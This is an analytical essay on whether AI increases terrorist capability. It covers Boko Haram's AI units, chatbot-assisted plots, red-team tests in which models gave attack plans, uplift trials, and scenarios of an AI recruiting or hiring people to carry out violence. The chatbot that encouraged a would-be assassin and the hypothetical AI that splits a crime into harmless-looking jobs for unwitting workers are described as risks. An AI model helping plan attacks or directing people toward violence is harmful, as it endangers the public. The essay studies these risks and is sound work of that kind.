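Israel had warning of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened, but had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. More surveillance would not have solved this problem, because officials would have interpreted the new information in the same way.

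Officials may disbelieve genuine warnings partly because they see so many false ones. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports a year, 100 of which concern real plots, and its analysts judge 95% of reports correctly. They will recognise 95 of the real plots but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of their alarms will be genuine. An officer who learns from experience that alarms are nearly always false will tend to doubt the next one. Officials whom Strom and colleagues interviewed in 2010 usually passed a report upwards if there was any chance of a link to terrorism, and the researchers feared that this would fill federal databases with weak reports.

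Officials can also examine a warning and wrongly dismiss it. The FBI read emails that an American army officer had exchanged with a radical cleric and concluded that they were part of his research. In November 2009 the officer opened fire on fellow soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cautions that hindsight can reveal missed opportunities but cannot show that taking them would have prevented the attack.

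The hypothetical group, with several thousand members, would produce far more clues than 19 hijackers did. But the first informant to describe a secret organisation of thousands that wanted to kill as many people as possible, perhaps under the direction of an AI, might well sound deluded. Such reports would quickly become more believable as separate people began to make them.

### Costs to civil liberties

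The state might also question, watch or search the 4,995 people whom the invented agency wrongly flagged. Laws against preparing an attack involve a similar trade-off. They let police step in before anyone dies, but courts must then judge what a person would have done from what he said, read or bought, and the earlier the arrest, the weaker that evidence tends to be.

Monitoring online speech affects far more people than arrests do. Europol reports that in 2025 European police assessed almost 82,000 pieces of online content for links to terrorism and sent about 61,000 referrals to 99 companies. Much extremist material is offensive but legal, so mistakes can suppress lawful speech. AI companies now report some users to the police and have to make similar judgements.

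The most serious abuses came after September 2001. The United States held suspects in secret prisons and at Guantanamo Bay, transferred others between countries outside the normal legal process, and used torture. Brookings says these practices and the use of force abroad contributed to the jihadist revival that followed, because recruiters could easily present them as a war on Islam. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 also greatly strengthened the movement. Policies like these may have prevented some attacks while making others more likely, and counts of foiled plots don't include the second effect.

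Respect for civil liberties can also help the police detect plots. About 40% of the foiled plots that Strom's team studied came to light through informers or the public. The team warned that profiling people by race, religion or ideology damages the trust of those closest to radical movements, who are most likely to hear of a plot first. A government that responded to the hypothetical group by treating a whole community as suspects could lose its best source of warnings.

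### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Intelligence services now divide their attention between terrorists and hostile states. In October 2026 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said that its work on terrorism and on state threats was "pretty much of equal scale", after state threats had grown fourfold, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reported that investigations of Iranian-linked operations had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain.

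In April 2026, for the first time in five years, the British government raised the national terrorism threat level to "severe", meaning that an attack is highly likely, according to The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026). McCallum, the head of MI5, attributed much of the increase to right-wing extremists, who are often very young. Intelligence from a recent MI5 investigation into a 13-year-old in Britain helped a foreign service prevent a lethal attack. MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) calls a sensible response to a fast-changing threat.

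In the United States, immigration enforcement has competed with counter-terrorism for investigators. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that the FBI had assigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement. The figures didn't show how many of those agents had worked on terrorism, so the effect on counter-terrorism is uncertain. If the pattern that Strom's team found still holds, ordinary police officers and members of the public will still notice many of the first clues. But half of the foiled plots in that study needed further investigation before the authorities had enough evidence to open a full inquiry, and that work takes time and experienced people.

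## What AI has given terrorists so far

Some people accused of planning attacks had asked a chatbot for help. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Evidence on how useful chatbots are to terrorists comes from interviews with former members of an armed group, criminal cases, tests of what chatbots will answer, and laboratory trials. Only the trials compare people who had AI with people who did not, and the participants were not terrorists.

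### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from north-eastern Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram is fighting the state. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts deaths from the conflict at about 43,000. One of the movement's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions for *God has helped us, and so will AI* (2026), whose title quotes a former commander.

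The former members named six AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Before attacks, the group asked about planning and about weapons that it had captured or couldn't get to work. It also sought tactical advice during operations and reviewed afterwards what had gone wrong. After a trench stopped an assault on a military base, the group asked about getting motorcycles over such obstacles, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. Some questions were general ones that anybody might ask. Others concerned explosives and attack planning, which AI companies train their models to refuse to help with, but trained users sometimes got answers anyway.

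Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed their questions up to commanders or to a dedicated AI unit of between five and 20 people, which queried the models, sent advice back down and managed the accounts and subscriptions. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that leaders limited access by rank to keep oversight. Shapiro found that terrorist leaders controlled money in much the same way. The arrangement also lets the faction keep the skill when one member dies or defects.

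Foreign jihadists taught much of this skill. Former ISWAP members said trainers visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, supplying laptops and teaching commanders how to prompt the models. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that a former member recalled trainers using a projector and a big screen. The rival faction got its own trainers from different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks Islamic State has probably given its other affiliates similar training.

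Boko Haram could hold such classes because it is a territorial armed group with camps that the police cannot reach. A clandestine group that put 50 of its leaders in one room would risk losing them all to a single tip to the police. But it might not need the classes, because its members could each use a chatbot at home, and in a rich country many would already know how.

The factions put considerable effort into AI but used it for conventional fighting. HSToday reports that some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons. That openness matters for the future, but it is not evidence that AI has brought the factions closer to having such weapons.

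### What the interviews can establish

Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, and Leadership says "over the past year". ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so the earlier dates probably belong to the events they described and the later ones to the interviews themselves. If so, the interviewees were recalling events from at least a year earlier, which involved models that are now old.

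There are good reasons to believe the broad picture. Members of two rival factions, trained by different people, gave similar accounts. Juelich has studied the conflict for almost a decade, and she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk about this at all takes a lot of trust-building. The factions also committed money and some of their more capable people to AI, which suggests their leaders thought it worked.

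Leaders can be wrong about that. Aum's leaders spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons that never harmed anybody. One former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He may well have been right, but a fighter who believes this will tend to credit AI for successful attacks and blame failures on something else.

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Measuring the improvement would be difficult because AI arrived together with other help. Juelich found that knowledge of AI was spreading between jihadist groups through the same channels that had long spread weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If a group's attacks improve after a foreign expert introduces it to AI, the improvement could be due to the expert's other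 skills.

The war was also changing for reasons unrelated to AI. Samuel (2025), in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, counted more than 300 incidents in north-eastern Nigeria and the Lake Chad Basin in the first part of 2025, and at least 16 military bases overrun by ISWAP. Cooperation between the region's armies had weakened at about the same time, which could explain much of the increase. A useful comparison would be between units that consulted AI and similar units that did not, fighting the same opponents in the same months. But the factions restricted access to AI by rank, so the units with the most access probably also had the best commanders.

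The deadliest attacks show no sign of a dramatic change. None of the world's twenty deadliest terrorist attacks of 2025 killed as many as 200 people. Boko Haram's factions, which had by then been learning to use AI for about two years, were among the groups responsible. AI could still have made the attacks deadlier.

### Plots in Europe and North America

Most of the plotters known to have used AI in Western countries are more like the lone attackers and small cells that police usually face than like a large, coordinated group. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It covers only the use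 of AI to prepare attacks and excludes propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI. It opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

A review by Broekaert and Webber, summarised in Small Wars Journal, found a marked increase in cases of plotters using chatbots during 2025. The plotters used them to learn faster, do research, picture how an attack might unfold and get step-by-step guidance. A patient person could have done most of this with a search engine, but a chatbot saves time and answers follow-up questions, which probably matters most to people who would otherwise have given up.

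The increase is hard to interpret because, as chatbots become part of ordinary life, plotters will use them whether or not they help, and investigators will check for chatbot use more often. Eleven cases in almost two years is also few compared with the 45 attacks that EU countries reported in 2025 alone, though police don't always disclose what they find on a suspect's phone.

Researchers choose these plots because AI was involved, so there is no comparison group. Before chatbots were common, about a fifth of known American plots went ahead. At that rate, we would expect two or three of twelve plots to go ahead even if AI made no difference, and there would be about a one in five chance that four or more did. With a dozen cases, researchers could detect a very large effect but couldn't tell a modest one from chance.

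Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps a broader list. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases worldwide in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. One of these cases is the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reported that an al-Qaida-aligned cell had used ChatGPT for research before the explosion.

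Seventy deaths in 30 cases is an average of just over two per case. If the total is close to 70, no single case was a mass-casualty attack. The figure also counts everyone who died in an attack whose planner had used AI, including people he would have killed without it, so it does not measure how many deaths AI added. Counting deaths linked to mobile phones in the same way would give a far larger number with the same flaw.

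### Harmful answers and real ability

Testers have had little trouble getting harmful answers. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. The models refused outright 57% of the time and gave help that Tech Against Terrorism rated as usable about a third of the time. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, obtained feasible attack plans from all four widely used platforms it tested. It published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

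Neither test measured a gain in ability. An answer gives someone uplift only if it is correct, it adds to what they could have found elsewhere, and they can act on it. Tech Against Terrorism asked its raters to consider the first two, since usable help had to go beyond what a web search easily provides. GAO confirmed through research and expert interviews that its plans were viable, but said the information in them wasn't new. Nobody in either test had to act on the answers.

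GAO found that the platforms mainly saved time. Each produced its plan in under 12 hours, and GAO thought the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. Saving a month on research makes little difference to an organisation that spends two and a half years on a plot, as al-Qaida did before September 2001. It could matter more for an angry teenager, who might otherwise lose interest in that time, or whose parents or the police might notice.

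Test results also depend on the pass mark. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a larger test of more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is sensible for a safety test, since one answer may be all an attacker wants, but a model that fails could still refuse nearly every request.

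### Trials with novices

Randomised controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to AI. Researchers have run several of these trials in biology because of the fear that AI could supply the tacit knowledge that Aum's scientists lacked.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. Novices, with or without access to large language models, attempted complex but harmless stand-ins for more worrying work. The researchers preregistered completion of a particular series of tasks as the measure of success. Very few people in either group finished the series, and access to the models did not improve the completion rate.

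That last fact limits what the trial can rule out. If 5% of novices would finish without AI and 10% would finish with it, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. So the result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

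Other results from the trial suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. Participants with AI were more willing to start tasks and got further through them, but did not finish more often. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory because they looked at many outcomes and had not committed to these in advance, which makes a chance result more likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that people learn manual technique and visual judgement better by watching someone than by reading. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, although the tacit knowledge she considers hardest to pass on is learned through years of working together, not from videos.

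Trials done on computers don't measure the same thing as laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with 57 biology novices. Ten had no scientific background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks that involved programming. Some of the questions came from standard tests of AI models' knowledge of biology. The laboratory researchers warn that people often treat scores on such tests as predictions of what a novice could do, although experts wrote the questions in technical language. They think the tests may overestimate how useful the models are to people without training.

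Neither trial closely resembles the thought experiment. A group of several thousand people would probably include a few trained biologists, and AI might affect their work quite differently from a beginner's. It could help them more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills, or less, because they know most of what it would say. The laboratory trial also tested individuals, who worked in a proper laboratory and had no need for secrecy. Aum had trained scientists and money, and still failed largely because of how it was run.

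Participants may also have used the models badly. The researchers suggest that future studies give participants more training in how to use them, and Boko Haram's trainers gave selected commanders this kind of training. If it makes a large difference, a trial of novices who lack it understates what an organised group could get from the same models.

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Better reasoning should produce fewer wrong answers and better diagnoses of failed experiments, so the small gains in the exploratory results might now be large enough to raise completion rates. Systems that work with images and video could also overcome some of the limits of text. But practice may still be the slowest part of the work, in which case better advice would make little difference. A null result from 2025 is not enough to determine which is true, so it is not a reason to feel reassured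 about the models of late 2026.

According to ASIS, AI companies responded to Juelich's study by saying that their protections had improved considerably since 2024, the year most of her evidence relates to. That may be true of the leading companies, but GAO still got its plans in the spring of 2026.

### Attempts, success and deaths

Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, their chance of success and their severity, each of which could rise separately. The evidence that AI has raised the attempt rate is thin. More known plots involve AI, but nobody has shown that the plotters would not have attempted an attack without it. One of Juelich's interviewees described another way AI could lead to more attacks. He said his faction had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, but had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. A group that loses fewer people can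 attack more often. This matters much more to an insurgent army with heavy losses than to a clandestine group whose attacks mostly fail because its members are arrested.

Help from AI would most naturally show up in success rates, because troubleshooting a weapon or reviewing a failed attack should prevent some of the blunders that ruin amateur plots. But only six of the 121 American plots in START's data failed entirely through the plotters' own doing. If AI had prevented all six failures, the number of plots with some success would have risen from 25 to 31 at most. This probably understates the importance of skill, because clumsy plotters are also easier to catch.

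On severity, Juelich's interviewees said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives. ASIS quotes her report on how such gains could combine, allowing operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The combined effect need not be large for each attack to matter a great deal in the tail of the distribution. In the model by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 62% of plots fail at each doubling of the potential death toll, because deadlier attacks take longer to prepare. If AI shortened the preparation, fewer might fail at each step:

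| Plots that fail at each doubling | Attacks killing at least 10, for each that kills at least 100 | Attacks killing at least 10, for each that kills at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 25 | 620 |
| 55% | 14 | 200 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |

A fall from 62% to 50% would make attacks that kill at least 1,000 people about six times as common, relative to those that kill at least ten. The figures in the last two rows are invented, and the model is only one possible explanation of the power law. Nothing in the cases so far suggests a change of this size. But an effect too small to notice in a few dozen plots could considerably change how often the rarest attacks happen, and the change would not show up in the statistics for years.

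### What AI companies can see

A person who asks a chatbot for help also tells the company that runs it what he is thinking about. In each of GAO's four tests, the requests triggered the platform's safeguards, which refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO still got its plans in the end, but a company that reviewed the triggered safeguards would have had a chance to notice the user and, if the danger looked serious, call the police.

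This could make up for warnings that may be lost when plotters use AI. Some plotters have revealed their plans by asking an informer or undercover officer for help. A plotter who gets help from a chatbot has less reason to approach anyone, and may also say less to friends and relatives. Whether he is harder or easier to catch then depends on what the chatbot's company looks for and how it responds to what it finds.

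False alarms are an especially severe problem for companies. Suppose a company has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 450 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, such as novelists, students and worried parents. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. Company staff could rule out most of them by reading their conversations, but this would expose the intimate thoughts of tens of thousands of innocent people to those staff. Reporting every flagged user to the police would be worse for privacy and would make the useful reports hard to find.

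Setting the threshold for a report is therefore hard, and outsiders know little about how well the present arrangements work. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit extremists' use of AI, and what is known about whether AI has changed their ability to carry out terrorism. GAO's covert tests do not answer either question.

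Chat logs are also useful after an arrest, as evidence of intent. A long series of questions about how to kill people is stronger evidence than an angry post, but it can also mislead, since people explore dark subjects with chatbots for many reasons. An organisation's leaders do not control these logs, whereas al-Qaida in Iraq's leaders chose to keep the papers that coalition forces captured near Sinjar and could have burned them.

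Large groups are much more exposed to this kind of monitoring than small ones, because every member who uses the service adds another chance of discovery. Boko Haram exposes fewer members by channelling questions through a small unit, but everyone else has to wait for answers. Monitoring also works only if the company reviews conversations, which it can do on its own servers but not on a model that someone else has downloaded and runs privately. Even if the company warned the government, in north-eastern Nigeria the authorities might be unable to reach the camp where the conversations took place.

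## Could an AI direct a human group to mass violence

No known group has killed anyone under the direction of an AI. Boko Haram's commanders asked AI systems for advice but gave the orders themselves. The evidence on whether an AI could direct a group comes from people who directed attackers from a distance, a website where software can hire human workers, and a few cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone to be violent.

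An AI could direct people in at least three ways, which differ mainly in how much those people know.

| Arrangement | What the people know | Who wants the killing | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers follow an AI | The aim, and that an AI leads them | The believers, perhaps after the AI has persuaded them | Islamic State's online recruits |
| Taskers do single paid jobs | Only their own job | The AI, or a person using it | Saboteurs hired online in Europe |
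| A human-led group hands command to an AI | The aim, and usually the AI's role | The group | The Mumbai gunmen and their handlers |

The several thousand people in the thought experiment already want to kill, so they most resemble a group that hands command to an AI. An AI without such a group would have to persuade or pay people.

### The voice on the phone in Mumbai

A remote planner directs attackers from a distance through messages or calls. The deadliest remotely directed attack took place in Mumbai in November 2008. Ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people over almost three days, while handlers in Pakistan talked to them by phone. Indian intelligence recorded many of the calls. The handlers passed on news, told the gunmen what to do next and ordered them to kill hostages. They also had to keep up the men's courage, and sometimes repeated an order several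 times before anyone obeyed it.

A capable AI could probably do most of what the handlers did in those three days, but their calls were only part of the reason so many people died. Lashkar-e-Taiba had chosen and armed the gunmen and trained them for months in Pakistan, out of reach of the Indian police. The gunmen killed about 17 people each on average, close to the number per killer at Tikrit, where the killers also had an organisation and a safe base.

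Indian forces killed nine of the gunmen and captured the tenth during the attack, but the handlers were too far away to reach. India later arrested one alleged handler, Zabiuddin Ansari, in 2012, after Saudi Arabia deported him.

### Islamic State's online planners

Islamic State later tried to remotely direct people it had not trained. According to *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), the United States and its allies had made it harder for the group to send fighters home to attack the West. Its leaders turned to planners who found local recruits through encrypted messages, advised them and chose their targets. According to War on the Rocks, most of these recruits had never met their instructors. They are therefore a closer parallel to the followers of an AI than the Mumbai gunmen are.

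*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) counted 38 plots and attacks in the United States inspired by Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017. Online planners had communicated with the plotters in at least eight of them. These planners were more active in Europe, where *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser and colleagues, 2016) found online instruction in 19 of the 38 plots it counted between 2014 and November 2016.

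Few of these plots killed anyone. The seven American ones in 2015 and 2016 killed nobody except some of the plotters. In Europe, the fatal attacks with the best evidence of online instruction were in France, where they killed an elderly priest and two people at a police officer's home. A lorry attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 killed 12 people. The attacker had been in touch with Islamic State at least once, but it is unclear how far anyone directed him.

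Fighters whom Islamic State had trained and sent killed 162 people in two attacks, in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016, while no remotely planned attack by untrained recruits came near 100 deaths. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the group presumably sent its most capable people and left the rest to planners who worked online.

The most prolific remote planner was probably Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens link him to at least two attacks that went ahead in France, and report that he may have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that the French authorities foiled in 2016. If so, at least two of his plots went ahead and at least nine failed. About the same share of American plots went ahead, most of them without a remote planner, so his help doesn't seem to have made plots much more likely to succeed.

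### Why the planners failed

The planners' main problem was that they couldn't tell who they were talking to. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who worked from Syria, introduced an American recruit to an FBI informant posing as a fellow plotter. Another of his recruits, in New York State, gathered three accomplices who all worked for the FBI.

The genuine recruits were often unskilled or mentally ill, and many talked too much. Some lost patience. In Boston in 2015, a man who had agreed with a planner to kill a particular person decided to attack police officers instead. Officers who had him under surveillance shot him dead. His contact with the planner had helped bring him to their attention. In Minnesota, a man refused when two planners asked him to carry out an attack.

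The planners were also few, and mostly in places where American and allied forces could kill them. Air strikes in 2015 and 2016 killed al-Sudani and three members of a group of about a dozen English-speaking planners in Raqqa. The number of American plots involving such planners fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016. A more recent analysis in Lawfare reports that only 34% of Islamic State's operations outside its main territories between July 2022 and September 2024 originated in Syria, Iraq or Afghanistan. Individuals or groups of friends carried out the rest without help from the organisation.

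Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens nevertheless called remote planning a "game changer". It allowed a small team to take part in far more plots than it could have staffed, and an earlier Lawfare article found that only 36% of the group's external operations had no known ties to its recruiters. One plot came close to causing mass casualties. In July 2017, a planner in Syria directed a group of brothers in Australia who tried to bomb an airliner, but the attempt failed at the airport because the luggage was too heavy. The evidence that remote planning increased the number of plots is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased deaths, though a single successful attack could have changed that.

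### Saboteurs who work for money

Since 2022, people working for Russia have used messaging apps to recruit saboteurs across Europe, mostly to set fires and damage property. These recruits are taskers, hired for a single job without necessarily knowing its purpose. Many wanted money and had no interest in the cause, and some seem not to have known who was paying them.

In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had found the work through an online account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. His contact later complained that Earl had acted too soon and would have done more damage if the two had coordinated. Nobody died, and British courts jailed Earl and several accomplices. In May 2024, another fire, which Poland later blamed on Russian intelligence, destroyed a Warsaw shopping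 centre with about 1,400 shops, also without killing anyone.

Compared with Islamic State's recruits, these taskers often did what their employers wanted. But setting fire to a building is much easier than killing many people, and the sponsors probably wanted disruption they could deny. The absence of deaths is therefore weak evidence of what taskers would do for an employer who wanted a massacre. The operations could also have done much more harm. Incendiary parcels caught fire at courier depots in Europe in July 2024, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said that only luck had kept one from igniting on a plane.

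Earl's dealings with his contact resemble the quarrels in al-Qaida in Iraq. A distant employer can offer payment and withhold it afterwards, but cannot stop an impatient man from acting early.

### Krook's criminal mastermind

An AI might take the employer's place. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares such a system to the character in a heist film who assembles a team of specialists and is the only one who knows the whole plan. The argument has four steps:

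1. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, can plan a project, send messages and make payments.
2. Online labour platforms let them hire people, which gives them the use of human hands and senses without any need for robots.
3. An agent could divide a crime into jobs that each look harmless, so the people who do them may have no idea that they are taking part in a crime.
4. The law may then find nobody to punish.

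The last step depends on what lawyers call innocent agency. Krook gives the old English case of a man who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She tasted it and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she knew nothing about the poison. A tasker who unknowingly helps with an attack would be in the wife's position, but an AI in the husband's position is not a legal person and cannot stand trial.

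Krook accepts that the courts can convict a person who told the AI to commit the crime. The law has a gap when a user asks for something lawful and the AI commits a crime to achieve it, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. Krook would fill this gap with strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and taskers who ignore commonly known risks and for developers whose systems cause serious public harm.

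Critics reply that the law already deals with people who hire others and don't ask how they get results. Victims can sue the user, and courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The legal gap matters less for mass violence, because a prison sentence would not deter a group set on killing as many people as possible. Liability might still make AI companies and labour platforms watch more carefully for such groups.

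### Why criminals rarely use unwitting helpers

The more practical objection is that people could already do all this. Anyone can advertise for strangers and hire them for separate jobs, yet serious crimes committed this way are rare. One occurred in February 2017, when two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they had thought they were filming a prank for a television show, and Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. But a state's agents had organised the killing and were at the airport, and one person died.

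Such cases may be rare partly because hiring and supervising so many strangers takes too much time and exposes the organiser. An AI would remove some of that difficulty. Another possible reason, which an AI would not change, is that some tasks in a serious crime are recognisably criminal, so someone has to know or at least suspect what they are helping to do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan consists of 40 jobs and each has a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance that all 40 go right is only 13%. If an AI notices every mistake and hires someone else to try again once, that chance rises to 90%. Now suppose that four of the jobs look suspicious to the people doing them, and each of those people has a 30% chance of calling the police. The chance that nobody calls is 24%, and hiring replacements doesn't help because nobody can take back a call to the police. The plan's overall chance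 of success falls to about 22%.

The 90% figure is also generous. People who don't know what their work is for can't tell when the result is useless, and compartmentalisation hampers research in secret weapons programmes for the same reason. The AI would have to find each mistake by itself, relying on reports from workers who have a reason to hide mistakes because they want to be paid.

### What happens when software hires people

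RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on the site about two weeks later. Almost a third (99) came through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs an AI posted on its own initiative, but some patterns suggest automation. The busiest account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart.

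Many of the jobs were trivial. Krook quotes an advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David at a club in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar classed 35 jobs as abusive, including creating online accounts in bulk, impersonating someone in job interviews, and checking facts about places and people. None of their categories of abuse involved violence.

Workers had little chance of knowing whom they were working for. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all those posted through the software channels. The median job still drew 29 applications.

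However, few of the 12,049 places the jobs offered seem to have been filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8% in one part of the study, but their other figures imply about 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job, did what it asked (following an Instagram page) and never heard back. The site was new, and later figures might be quite different, but its first weeks are much better evidence that people will apply to work for software than that software can manage them.

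Simple screening might also catch crude abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar devised seven rules that flagged 52 of 303 jobs, and only one of the 52 was harmless. They wrote the rules after studying those same 303 jobs, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, particularly if the people or programs posting them were trying to avoid notice.

### Can a chatbot persuade someone to kill?

An AI that relied on believers rather than paid taskers would have to make them want to kill. There is evidence that AI systems can change beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they favoured by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. That chatbot was arguing for the truth. A chatbot might be able to persuade people of falsehoods in the same way, but the small number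 of attackers among sympathisers shows that changing someone's answer on a questionnaire is far from enough to make them commit murder.

The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging political violence is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. The chatbot replied "I'm impressed" when he told it he was an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen.

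Krook treats the chatbot, Sarai, as something like an accomplice, and notes that in English law a few encouraging words can be enough to make someone an accomplice. But Chail already had the plan and the crossbow when he created Sarai on 2 December. The judge found that he had conceived the plan earlier that year, before he became psychotic (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). A psychiatrist who treated Chail thought he had been lonely, depressed and particularly vulnerable to encouragement, so Sarai's messages may well have strengthened his resolve.

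The chatbot's messages may also have protected the Queen. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided he was not a killer and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in hospital.

The chatbot mostly agreed with whatever Chail wrote and had no plan of its own. His case shows that a vulnerable person can take a chatbot's words very seriously, but it is weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade someone to kill if that were its goal.

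As of December 2025, it was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to draw someone into political violence, according to Allen's *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025), though a French court was considering one that looked similar. Krook also cites a report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. These are very few cases among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but others could easily go unnoticed unless someone attacks and investigators read the messages.

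Harrison Dupré reports in *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists* that Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that chatbots might be programmed to spread violent extremism "or, even worse, decide" to do it. Hall later tested a chatbot that posed as an Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. Its creator had probably meant it as a joke. Allen takes the danger seriously but points out that people have to seek out such chatbots, which limits how many can be recruited.

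An AI that approached people itself would not have that limit. By Jenkins's figures for American jihadists, it would take about 1.8 million sympathisers to produce 3,000 people who would plot an attack. An AI might be able to talk to that many people, which no human recruiter could do, but any of them could report it. If only one in 10,000 reported it, the police would receive 180 reports, the first probably long before the AI had found its 3,000 followers.

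### From recruitment to attack

An AI leader would have different effects on each link in the chain from willing people to mass death.

| Link | What an AI leader might add | What would still get in the way | Evidence for the AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing people | Thousands of conversations at once | Few people want to kill, and some would report the AI | Experiments on beliefs, and one confirmed case of violence |
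| Planning | Faster and more thorough plans | False or incomplete reports from members | Boko Haram used AI for planning, with no measured effect on deaths |
| Secrecy and coordination | Fewer couriers and middlemen who could betray the group | Informers, surveillance and records of the messages | Almost none |
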